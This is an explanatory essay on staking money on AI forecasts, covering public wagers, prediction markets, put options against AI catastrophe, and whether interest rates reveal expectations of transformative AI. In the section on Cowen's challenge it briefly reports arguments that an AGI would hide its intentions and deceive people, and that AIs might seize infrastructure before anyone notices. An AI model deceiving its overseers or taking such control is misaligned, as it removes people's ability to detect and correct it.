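# Betting on forecasts of AI progress with shares, prediction markets and public wagers, and the limits of such bets

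## How a bet expresses a forecast

People who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, or about how it will affect the world, sometimes stake money on their forecasts. Some buy shares in AI companies or bet that those shares will fall. Others trade on prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A few make public wagers against a named opponent. Advocates of betting think that staking money makes forecasters specify what they expect and by when, and discourages them from claiming more than they believe. The economist Alex Tabarrok repeated his quip that "a bet is a tax on bullshit" in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). How much anyone can learn from a bet depends on its odds, the kind of contract, and exactly what has to happen for it to pay.

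### One disagreement, three ways to stake it

Estimates of how much AI will speed up economic growth over the next ten years vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over a decade with the view that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. For scale, output per head grew by roughly 2% a year over the 20th century. A contributor to *The Great Inflection*, a debate on the subject in Asterisk, calculated that ten years of 20% growth would produce about 90 years' worth of progress.

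In August 2026 five people made a private bet on a version of this disagreement and published the terms as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At the 20th-century pace, growth of 15% would take about seven years.

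Much of the document deals with cases where the growth figure could be misleading. Because the bettors measure growth from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession does not count. They count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Bettors call such a written rule the resolution criterion, and different people will choose different criteria for what sounds like the same question. For example, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet on productivity growth over the decade instead, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

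Forecasters can also bet through prediction markets. The brokerage Robinhood lists contracts on US growth in particular years, each covering a bracket such as 2.6% to 3.0%. A contract pays $1 if growth lands in its bracket and nothing otherwise. Buyers can sell to another trader at any time before the result. Someone who expects AI to speed up growth could buy the top bracket in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030*, which covers "6.1% or above". But that bet differs from MacAskill's claim. It pays the same $1 whether growth is 7% or 20%, it depends on total output rather than output per head, and it doesn't cover a boom that starts in 2031.

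The third route is a position in shares, which doesn't pay out directly on growth. A believer might buy shares in a chipmaker, expecting an AI boom to require many chips, while a sceptic might bet against the same shares. Both bets add an assumption about how growth and the chipmaker's fortunes are related.

### Short sales, puts and calls

Buying a share is a bet that its price will rise, and the buyer can lose no more than the purchase price. To bet on a fall, an investor can make a short sale, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor borrows a share at $60 and sells it at once. If the price drops to $40, the investor buys a share, returns it to the lender and keeps $20. If the price rises to $80, the investor loses $20 by doing the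 same. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise. The short seller also pays interest on the borrowed share, owes the lender any dividend, and may have to provide more collateral.

The buyer of an option can lose no more than the premium, the non-refundable price of the option. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a fixed date. A call option gives the right to buy on the same terms. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* gives the example of an investor who expects a $72 share to fall and buys a put with a strike price of $70. The premium is $2.20 a share, and a standard contract covers 100 shares, so the put costs $220. If the investor holds the put until it expires, they break even if the share is then at $67.80.

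Two weeks later the share has dropped to $60 and the put is worth $1,020, so selling it would bring a profit of $800. In the regulator's example, though, the investor holds on in hope of a further fall. The share recovers to $75 by the final date, and the investor loses the whole $220 paid for the put despite having been right that the share would fall. Because options expire, a sceptic about AI shares who buys puts has to be roughly right about the timing of a fall too.

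A call works the same way, but as a bet that the share will rise. With the share at $68, a call with a strike price of $70 and the same $2.20 premium breaks even at $72.20. If the share rises to $80 and the call's price rises to $1,020, the buyer can sell the call for a profit of $800. If the share is at $65 when the call expires, the buyer loses only the $220 premium.

The premium is easy to confuse with the option's notional value, which is the market value of the shares it covers. The put in the example cost $220 but covered 100 shares at $72, so its notional value was $7,200, about 33 times the premium. A news story about an investor with "$7,200 of puts" might describe somebody who stands to lose $220. The ratio is also why options appeal to people with strong views and little money.

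### From odds and prices to probabilities

The growth wager has odds of 4:1, meaning that the sceptics put up $4 for every $1 from the fast-growth side. To turn this into a probability, call the chance of fast growth *p* and ask at what value of *p* the fast-growth side would neither gain nor lose on average. They win $240,000 with probability *p* and lose $60,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so they break even when

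*p* × 240,000 = (1 − *p*) × 60,000

which gives *p* = 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. In general the break-even probability is a bettor's own stake divided by the two stakes added together. The published terms call this 20% the "implied probability" of fast growth.

The price of a prediction-market contract translates even more directly into a probability. In Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2036*, the bracket from 1.6% to 2.0% stood at 20 cents late in 2026. A buyer pays 20 cents for a chance at $1, and breaks even on average if that chance is 20%. The odds are again 4:1, because the buyer risks 20 cents to gain 80. The prices of neighbouring brackets can be added together. The four from 1.1% to 3.0% cost 58 cents in total, which implies a 58% probability that growth in 2036 will be much like growth today.

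Some contracts pay if a number ends up above a threshold. The difference between the prices of two such contracts gives the implied probability that the number will end up between their thresholds. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a study of the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States, gives an example with the Federal Reserve's interest rate at the end of 2025. The contract for a rate above 4.0% last traded at 40 cents and the one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents, which implies an 18% probability of a rate in between.

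An implied probability need not be anyone's forecast. At these odds, the bet looks good to MacAskill whether he thinks the chance of fast growth is 25% or 70%, and it looks good to Moll at an estimate of 19% or 1%. If both care only about the expected payment, their bet shows only that MacAskill puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below.

The arithmetic also takes for granted that money earns no interest while the bet runs, that nobody charges fees, and that a dollar is equally useful whoever turns out to be right. None of these is quite true, and the errors can be large:

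- Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Twenty cents would grow to about 30 cents over the ten years until the 2036 contract settles, so the trader needs a chance of about 30%, not 20%, to do as well. Some exchanges compensate for this: Interactive Brokers offered payments at a yearly rate of 3.83% on its contracts in April 2025. The August 2026 wager avoids the problem, since nobody hands over money before the end and the stakes rise with consumer prices. In exchange, each side has to trust the other to pay.
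- A fee of one cent on a 20-cent contract moves the break-even point to 21%.
- If fast growth made everyone so rich that an extra dollar was only half as useful, the fast-growth side would need a chance of one in three to accept 4:1.

The economist Bryan Caplan staked $2,000 against Matthew Barnett's $500 that world output will not jump 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. They fixed the stakes as amounts of a US share index bought in July 2023 because, as Caplan explained in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett is right.

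Market prices can drift from probabilities for other reasons too, among them the extra return that traders demand for bearing risk.

### What the price already contains

In a private wager the opponent is one person, who may be wrong, but someone who buys or shorts a share bets against a price that thousands of traders have helped to set, many of them well informed. The efficient market hypothesis is the standard reason for thinking such bets are hard to profit from. In its ordinary form, which Econlib, an online economics library, calls the "semistrong" version, the hypothesis is that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using that information.

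The economist John Cochrane explained in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* how share prices come to reflect news. If news suggests that a company will be worth more, traders buy its shares and push up the price until the news no longer offers a profit. By this reasoning, a forecaster who has read the latest test results for a new AI model has no edge over the market, because other traders have read them too. Cochrane cited evidence that professional fund managers do not systematically beat a broad, passive investment. He also noted that share prices do not fully reflect inside information, since they usually move a good deal when it comes out. This exception to market efficiency could matter for AI, because employees of the leading developers know things about unreleased models that traders do not.

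The hypothesis allows for a market crash, as long as nobody could have predicted it from what people knew at the time. Economists also don't take the hypothesis literally. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the extreme version "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it cost money. He thought a weaker version was more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it earned.

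Fama considered it a more serious difficulty that testing whether a price is right requires a model of what the price should be. If the two prices differ, either could be wrong. Suppose an investor concludes that a chipmaker's shares are far too cheap given how soon human-level AI will arrive. Other investors may have overlooked something, or this investor may be wrong about how human-level AI would affect the chipmaker.

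### Capabilities, profits and social effects

Bets about AI often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary and each bet has to specify its own. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or that ends humanity. This second term is defined by AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities, so a person can expect one without the other.

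A bet on "AI progress" can concern the capabilities of AI systems, the profits of AI companies, or the effects of AI on society. Forecasts about these can come true separately, though people tend to think of them together.

Suppose several companies build systems that can do everything a paralegal does. Competition drives the price down to the cost of running the systems, and the courts require a human to prepare each filing. A forecaster who bet on the capability wins, even though no developer makes money and law offices work much as they did before.

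Surveyed experts do separate the questions in roughly this way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public to imagine a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, and less from beliefs about how soon it will arrive. These forecasts are guesses about a world nobody has seen, and the economists may be too attached to past growth rates. But an economist who expects such modest growth can accept all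 of MacAskill's claims about capabilities and still take Moll's side of the bet.

A chipmaker can also earn record sums, and its shareholders can do very well, while AI developers race to build data centres. This can happen before anybody knows whether the data centres will produce much better models, and even if they never do and the economy goes on growing at 2%. AGI could also arrive without enriching the chipmaker, so somebody who expects AGI by 2030 and buys the chipmaker's shares is also forecasting who will end up with the money.

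AI could still have social effects if models stopped improving today and free versions left their developers with no profit. Employers could spend the next ten years reorganising clerical work around the models they already have, and many clerks would lose their jobs. There may be early signs of this. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite Danish research that found a similar decline, but no link between the decline and whether a firm had adopted the technology.

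## The view that people who fear AI catastrophe should bet on it

The economist Tyler Cowen has been asking since 2024 why people who fear that AI will kill everyone hold so few investments that would gain from bad news about AI. His question draws on an older argument that anyone who makes claims about the future should be willing to bet on them.

### The general case for betting

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that universities reward researchers for telling a good story, whether or not they turn out to be right. He proposed markets in "idea futures", where anybody could bet on the outcome of a scientific controversy. Newspapers could then print the current odds as a measure of informed opinion.

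One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about thirty years before geologists began to take the theory seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1:4, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Opponents who thought the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the market's estimate at 20%. As evidence for drift built up, Wegener or his children could have sold his bets at a profit before the question was settled.

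Hanson also wanted people to use the markets as insurance. A company founded in 1989 to develop cold fusion was gambling that the effect was real and that the company could develop the technology better than its rivals. By betting against cold fusion, its founders could have insured themselves against the first risk. Under Hanson's scheme, then, someone who bet against cold fusion might have believed in it.

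Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later tried a small version of the idea. They set up a market for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, as Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) described.

Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" in a dispute over the 2012 US presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times, which hosted his blog, thought this improper, partly because Silver might look like a partisan with money on Barack Obama. Tabarrok replied, in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), that Silver should be happy to take either side at the odds his model implied, and could toss a coin to decide which. But a coin toss wouldn't reward Silver for accurate odds, because he would break even on average whatever odds he stated. He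 would have a better reason to state accurate odds if the critic picked the side. Tabarrok's main argument doesn't depend on the coin toss. People who don't believe what they say should expect to lose more by betting on it than people who do, so a willingness to bet is some evidence of honest belief.

Bryan Caplan, who took the sceptical side of a growth bet described above, promises to bet on any public statement he makes or else retract it. He compared a single bet to a tennis match, which the worse player may win by luck, and a long record to a tennis ranking in *What a Bet Shows*, a post on Bet On It. His record was then 14 wins out of 14. In January 2021, he wrote in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically* that he expected it to reach 22 out of 22 within two weeks. He also thinks that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about.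 But another post on Econlib argued that people have many reasons to turn down a bet besides the fear of losing money.

Some readers of Caplan's 2021 post were unimpressed by his record. One, who had worked at a hedge fund, said Caplan essentially bets on the status quo and finds people who will generally give him even odds. In financial markets, a strategy like this earns small, steady gains until one rare event wipes them out. Caplan denied in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* that he simply takes the consensus side, since he finds consensus views on interesting questions "innumerate and paranoid". Still, I do not expect a record like this to carry over to bets on AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe would be a rare event.

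### Positions that hedge other positions

The economist Noah Smith made what has become the standard objection in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). Another economist, Brad DeLong, had given him 50:1 odds against US inflation going above 5% by July 2015. Taken alone, Smith's acceptance suggests that he put the chance of high inflation above about 2%. But Smith had also bet against high inflation, giving Patrick Chovanec only 25:1 odds.

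The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation went above 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it didn't, he would lose one dinner and win one. He could not lose, whatever he thought about inflation, and so nobody could learn his opinion from either bet. (The hedge may have been less tidy than this. According to DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, DeLong owed nothing if unemployment averaged below 6% over the same year. Unless Chovanec had agreed to the same condition, high inflation with low unemployment would have cost Smith both bets.)

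Smith argues more generally that the risk of any bet depends on what else the bettor owns, so an outsider would need to see someone's whole portfolio to work out what they believe. People can also hedge against sadness, for instance by betting that a politician they dislike will win.

Cowen agreed. In a tweet that Smith quoted, he said that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* includes a passage in which he had once asked how scholars would feel about having to publish their investments, which he called their "real bets". So his challenge over AI is about people's portfolios, and a $100 wager with a friend wouldn't satisfy him.

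Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can tell what a stranger believes from their portfolio. Most people choose their investments by a rule of thumb and then leave them alone for years, whereas someone who bets on inflation is almost certainly thinking about inflation. Tabarrok similarly argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that there are far more possible futures than assets, so portfolios leave out most of what people believe, and most private bets are hard to hedge. Cowen answered that a bet too small to matter to someone's finances is mostly an expression of loyalty, like supporting a sports team.

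I think Caplan and Tabarrok are more convincing about small private wagers, since hardly anyone will go to the trouble that Smith did. Smith's objection is much stronger against the large positions in ordinary financial markets that Cowen wants to see, because investors use those for hedging.

In his 2021 post, Caplan gives another argument for preferring direct bets to shares. If he expects unemployment to fall to 4%, he has no particular reason to buy shares, because their prices may already reflect the fall. This argument is less useful to people who fear AI, because they can't easily say that share prices already reflect a large chance of catastrophe, and most of them don't claim that they do.

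### Cowen's challenge

Cowen addressed his first version to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) he listed ten answers he had heard on asking whether they had thought about being short the market, all of which he considered poor:

- Why should they have to gamble?
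- They had already made money on Nvidia, the AI chipmaker.
- They didn't know how to short, or amateurs shouldn't.
- The stock market had failed to predict Hitler and the Second World War.
- Nobody could cash in if the world ended very suddenly, and an AGI would have reason to deceive people.
- They didn't know when the world would end.
- They could earn much more by owning Nvidia.
- They weren't buying shares anyway.
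- Money would be no use if the world was ending soon.
- If the world didn't end, things would be really great.

He left most of the refutations to the reader. He answered the objection that shorting is gambling by saying that a short position is a hedge for anyone who holds these views. He was surprised that people who didn't know how to short had no plans to ask an AI, given that they expected AI to become powerful enough to destroy them.

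Cowen concludes that market prices give the pessimists' predictions "zero support", which he takes as evidence that the predictions are wrong. He also suspects that the pessimists don't fully believe them, because they haven't bought any protection. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other, and Smith's objection about hedging applies only to the second.

The same month, in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, Cowen responded to the claim that nobody can short the apocalypse. He said a short seller could profit before the end, because prices should fall at least partly as signs of trouble appear. People at a conference in Berkeley had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an AGI would hide its intentions. Cowen replied that they were then predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would persuade any more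 investors in the next twenty years. He asked why they were already convinced if their case would never become more convincing.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he proposed that a worried person spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are far "out of the money", meaning that the strike price is well below the current price, and keep everything else in shares. If the fears prove mistaken, the premiums were unnecessary insurance. This trade is much easier to defend than a short sale, because the buyer can lose only the premium and can still expect shares to rise.

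Cowen doesn't accept AI shares as a substitute. He said that somebody can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return by owning shares, so owning them is an easy bet.

### What the puts would cost and pay

Suppose that a one-year put with a strike price 40% below the current level of a share index costs 0.5% of its notional value. Then $10,000 buys puts on $2 million of shares. If the index has fallen 60% when the puts expire, it is 20 percentage points below the strike price, and the puts pay 20% of $2 million, or $400,000. The buyer breaks even on average if the yearly chance of this is

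10,000 / 400,000 = 2.5%

The buyer might use options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund was at $773.14 on 12 August 2026 (Kass, 2026, *Some Favorable News on Cannabis Rescheduling*). The strike price would be about $464 and the premium $3.87 a share, or $387 for a standard contract, so $10,000 would buy about 26 contracts. If the fund fell to $309, each contract would pay about $15,500.

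The result is sensitive to the size of the crash:

| Fall in the index when the puts expire | Payment on $10,000 of puts | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | nothing | none |
| 50% | $200,000 | 5% |
| 60% | $400,000 | 2.5% |
| 80% | $800,000 | 1.25% |

The 0.5% premium is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against the general level of option prices. The VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month, was 15.85 on 24 August 2026 (Kass, 2026, *Monday’s After-Hours Advancers and Decliners*), which means typical swings of about 16% a year. At that volatility, a put this far below the market is worth almost nothing under the Black–Scholes formula, a standard option-pricing model. Sellers charge more because crashes happen more often than the formula implies and many investors want protection from them. A premium of 0.5% corresponds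 to a volatility of a little over 30%, about twice the VIX, so it includes a large allowance for crashes. If the real price were half as high, the break-even chances would also halve.

The table also leaves out selling early, which is what Cowen means by cashing in before the end. If the index had dropped 30% after six months and traders' expected volatility had jumped to 45%, the index would still be above the strike price, but the options would be worth roughly $75,000 under the formula. A serious scare could therefore be profitable even if shares never fell by 40%.

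Another reason to buy the puts is that they pay out when the buyer's other investments have done badly. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund would lose $300,000 in a 60% crash and get $400,000 from the puts. People routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so a cautious investor might want these puts even if the yearly chance of a crash were below 2.5%.

This makes the trade more attractive but also a poor test of sincerity. A wealthy investor who has never thought about human extinction might buy the same puts because AI shares look like a bubble. A pessimist who keeps most of their savings in cash has less to protect, so "I am not buying stocks" is a better answer than Cowen allows.

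### People who expect a boom first

The science writer Tom Chivers replied that his median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a non-trivial chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Marginal Revolution quoted the reply before making the proposal about puts.

Yglesias (2026) defended a similar position in September, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He described the safety view as two claims, that AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way and that this has a non-trivial chance of leading to extinction. The chance of extinction drives the policy recommendations, but the acceleration matters more to an investor. The people he knows in AI safety had told him to buy Nvidia shares, or to get a job at the AI developer Anthropic and be paid partly in shares.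 Some recommended buying large amounts of out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off if the market rises rapidly. He thinks that, for an investor, the opposite of the safety position is "it's all a bubble".

These are good reasons not to short the market outright, and I think they show that Cowen's original question was badly posed. Someone who expects a boom can consistently decline to bet against it. But these aren't reasons to avoid the puts. An investor who thinks there is a 90% chance that shares do well this year and a 5% chance that they fall by 60% should want to own shares. The same investor should also want the puts, even though the median outcome is excellent, because the puts cost $10,000 and their expected payoff from the crash alone is $20,000.

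Profits on Nvidia shares don't show whether AI will cause a catastrophe, either. The blog Strange Loop Canon pointed out that buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will become big and influential. That bet pays whether or not AI also becomes deadly. Yglesias himself found it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism about AI.

In practice, though, the boom could stop the puts from paying out even if a crash follows. Suppose the index rises by 50% in the months after the investor buys the puts, and then falls by 60% from its peak. It ends the year at 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its starting level, which is exactly the strike price, so the puts pay nothing. The investor could buy new puts with higher strike prices as the market rises, but would pay another premium each time, so someone who expects a faster boom should expect to pay more for this protection.

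Share prices could also hold up while people's prospects got worse. If highly automated companies kept making large profits, shareholders might see little reason to sell until very late.

Another objection is that $10,000 a year is a lot of money for most people. It is 2% of a $500,000 portfolio and 10% of a $100,000 one. Cowen's 2024 advice to spend a small percentage of one's wealth is more sensible, and a person with modest savings can still buy a single contract.

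### Catastrophe without warning

The second half of Chivers's reply, that nobody collects on the puts if AI kills everyone before markets react, is harder to answer. Cowen returned to this point in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), quoting a Twitter user who believed that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that this user was already worried about one. He thought it strange to expect the problems to multiply in public, for instance through cyber incidents, without other people or the markets ever noticing. He also asked how anyone can know about the end now if it will be sudden and hidden.

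Strange Loop Canon began from much the same position. It argued that investors make money by being right before others agree with them, so refusing to bet implies that others will never agree. Its author asked why pessimists wouldn't at least keep renewing long-dated puts, unless they expected the catastrophe to be almost instantaneous. But he changed his mind while working through the problem, and concluded that no bet is available to those who do expect this. He considered having a bank design a special product, such as an "AI Collapse Linked Note", but this would still need some visible event to trigger the payment.

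I agree that the no-warning reply succeeds for people who really hold that view. Cowen fairly asks how they know there would be no warning, but his question doesn't make the puts more useful to them. He adds that someone who buys the puts out of savings and then dies suddenly hasn't consumed any less. That is true if they would never have spent the money, but they might otherwise have spent it on a holiday or donated it to AI safety research.

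Cowen's argument also has a gap, because persuading investors of the danger might not move prices. Investors might come to believe in a 10% chance of extinction and keep their shares anyway, because no other asset would be worth more to them if everyone died. A calculation from the blog Model Thinking, reposted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), formalises this point. In it, an investor divides their money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom makes the investor value the future less and affects how much they spend now, but it doesn't change the best mix of investments. The model assumes, however, that the average return and riskiness of shares stay constant over time. This rules out the slide in prices that Cowen expects, so the model can't be used to test whether the slide would happen. It does show that fear of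 extinction alone needn't make people switch from shares to bonds.

Events in early 2026 partly support each side. By then, worries that AI would undermine existing business models had pushed software shares a third below their peak of the previous year, and IBM fell 13% on 23 February, according to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Prices can therefore react to fears about AI before the feared events happen. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, Krugman mentioned reports that a fictional memo from 2028, written by Citrini Research, had caused part of one Monday's fall, though he didn't know whether this was true. But the memo was about economic disruption, and *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* criticized finance writers for treating such scenarios as the extreme risks of AI and leaving out the possibility that everyone dies.

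The S&P 500, meanwhile, was almost unchanged from the end of 2025. Puts on the index would have gained next to nothing from the panic, whereas puts on software companies could have done very well. Cowen dismissed the worry about which shares to bet against, saying that if people can't tell, the risk can't be that systemic. I don't find this convincing, because a danger to everyone could first appear as trouble in a few industries, with gains in others offsetting their losses in the index.

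### How high a probability the puts require

Even a person who expects plenty of warning may have good reason to turn the puts down. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly, or about 2.2% a year. The puts in the example break even only if the index has a 2.5% chance each year of falling by 60%. Crashes from other causes aside, they would lose money on average even if such a crash preceded every catastrophe. If only half of the catastrophes came with a crash that left time to collect, the chance of a usable payout would be 1.1% a year. Crashes from other causes would raise that chance, but US shares have fallen that far within twelve months only during the Great Depression.

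Someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe over ten years is assuming a 6.7% chance each year. For that person, the puts are a good bet if at least 37% of catastrophes would follow a crash the buyer could profit from. The buyer does not need to know the date, because the puts can be renewed every year at a known cost.

These numbers depend on the assumed premium. A deeper crash, an early sale or a wish for insurance would make the puts worth buying at lower probabilities. They would be worth less if the winner had little use for the money, a problem discussed in a later section. But many sincere and frightening beliefs about AI don't justify this trade. A 20% chance of everyone dying within ten years would be an excellent reason to change government policy, but someone who believes in that chance could still reasonably decide that the puts are too expensive.

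Cowen's challenge is much harder to answer for people who think catastrophe is more likely than not within a decade and who also expect a series of alarming incidents before it. He says few of them, if any, have bought the puts.

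## The view that interest rates show investors do not expect transformative AI soon

Cowen's challenge to people who fear AI concerned share prices. A related argument, about interest rates, also applies to people who expect AI to make everybody rich. In *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, whether they expected it to bring abundance or extinction. Rates were low, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was further away than many people in AI safety believed, or bond investors were making an enormous mistake from which those people could profit.

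The argument is about real interest rates. If a bond yields 4% a year and investors expect prices to rise by 2.5%, its real rate is about 1.5%. Inflation-protected government bonds give a more direct measure, because their payments rise with consumer prices.

### How abundance and extinction both raise rates

Someone who lends money gives up spending now to spend more later. This is a poor deal for people who will soon be much richer, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or who may die before they can spend the money. If many people come to expect either outcome, they save less and try to borrow more, and the real interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to postpone spending.

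Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, the rule is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

where

- *r* is the real interest rate per year;
- *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later;
- *θ* is how strongly people dislike uneven consumption (at *θ* = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half the benefit from an extra dollar, and at *θ* = 2 a quarter);
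- *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption;
- *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.

The post includes *δ* in *ρ* and uses *σ* for *θ*. In the later academic paper, *σ* stands for 1/*θ*, which can confuse readers of both.

The rule is based on how much a lender must get back next year to make up for a dollar today. If *θ* = 1 and everyone's consumption will grow by 30%, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.3 as much as a dollar today, so the lender needs $1.30. A 5% chance that nobody will be alive to collect raises this to $1.30 / 0.95, or about $1.37. Impatience adds a little more. When the percentages are small, multiplying these factors gives nearly the same answer as adding the terms of the formula.

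With *θ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1%, the rule gives:

| What people expect | *ρ* + *θg* + *δ* | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 1 + 2 + 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 30% a year | 1 + 30 + 0 | 31% |
| Growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction | 1 + 2 + 5 | 8% |

Chow and colleagues work through the first two cases. They note that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

This simple version treats growth as certain. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), also gives a formula for uncertain growth, which subtracts *θ*² times half the variance of growth. Suppose *θ* is 2 and AI news raises expected growth by one percentage point, which alone would raise the real rate by two points. If the same news also raises the standard deviation of growth from almost nothing to ten points, people save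 more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by two points and cancels the rise. For the same reason, fear of a disaster that leaves survivors poor tends to lower rates, because savings would be especially valuable afterwards, whereas fear of extinction tends to raise them, because nobody would be left to use the savings.

The rule also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. A writer in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" can take different forms. The academic paper discusses a model by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep money useful however rich people become. For example, someone who expects AI to invent an expensive treatment for ageing has a good reason to save. In that model, a coming boom wouldn't raise rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

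### What the forecasts of 2022 implied

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was still below zero in March 2022 but ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real rate of −2.4%, which meant its buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year for 50 years.

Chow and colleagues estimated what interest rates would have been if investors believed in short timelines. They used 2022 estimates by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast transformative AI from trends in computing power, and smoothed them into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would be "unaligned", meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and would kill everyone. Otherwise, they assumed, growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year.

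Their model then predicts a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. Even 2.8% was well above the actual rate, so the authors put more weight on the difference between the two predictions, about three percentage points, than on their levels. Shorter timelines would raise the predicted rate more, by 6.5 points for a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 and by 13 points for a 50% chance by 2027.

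A rough calculation shows where the three points come from. Cotra's yearly chances compound to about 63% over the 30 years. Suppose a 30-year bond is worthless to its owner if transformative AI arrives in that time, because the owner is either dead or too rich for the money to matter. The bond is then worth 37% of its value without that risk, and an extra return of about 3.4% a year would make up the difference. The full model gives slightly less, because a boom that starts in 2050 has little time to make anybody rich by 2052. Whether AI is aligned hardly affects the model, because death and wealth both reduce the bond's value to its owner. If the chance of unaligned AI goes from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

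The argument is much weaker against moderate forecasts. The authors estimate that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 10% chance would add half a point. Real rates often move that far for other reasons, so a forecast of a 10% chance by 2043 is compatible with bond prices. The authors therefore say that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years, but make a weaker claim about longer ones.

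### Evidence from past rates

Earlier studies found only a modest link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame bad measurement. Most old bonds had no protection against inflation, so researchers had to guess the inflation rate that investors expected, usually by projecting past inflation forward. In September 2023 this method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

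Inflation-protected bonds show real interest rates without an estimate of expected inflation, but they have existed for only a few decades. The paper plots their yields against later growth for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and finds that higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The fitted line turns a US real rate of 1.6% into a forecast of 2.6% annual growth over the following decade, though the paper acknowledges that this takes the fit "far too seriously". The periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the plots contain far fewer independent observations than points.

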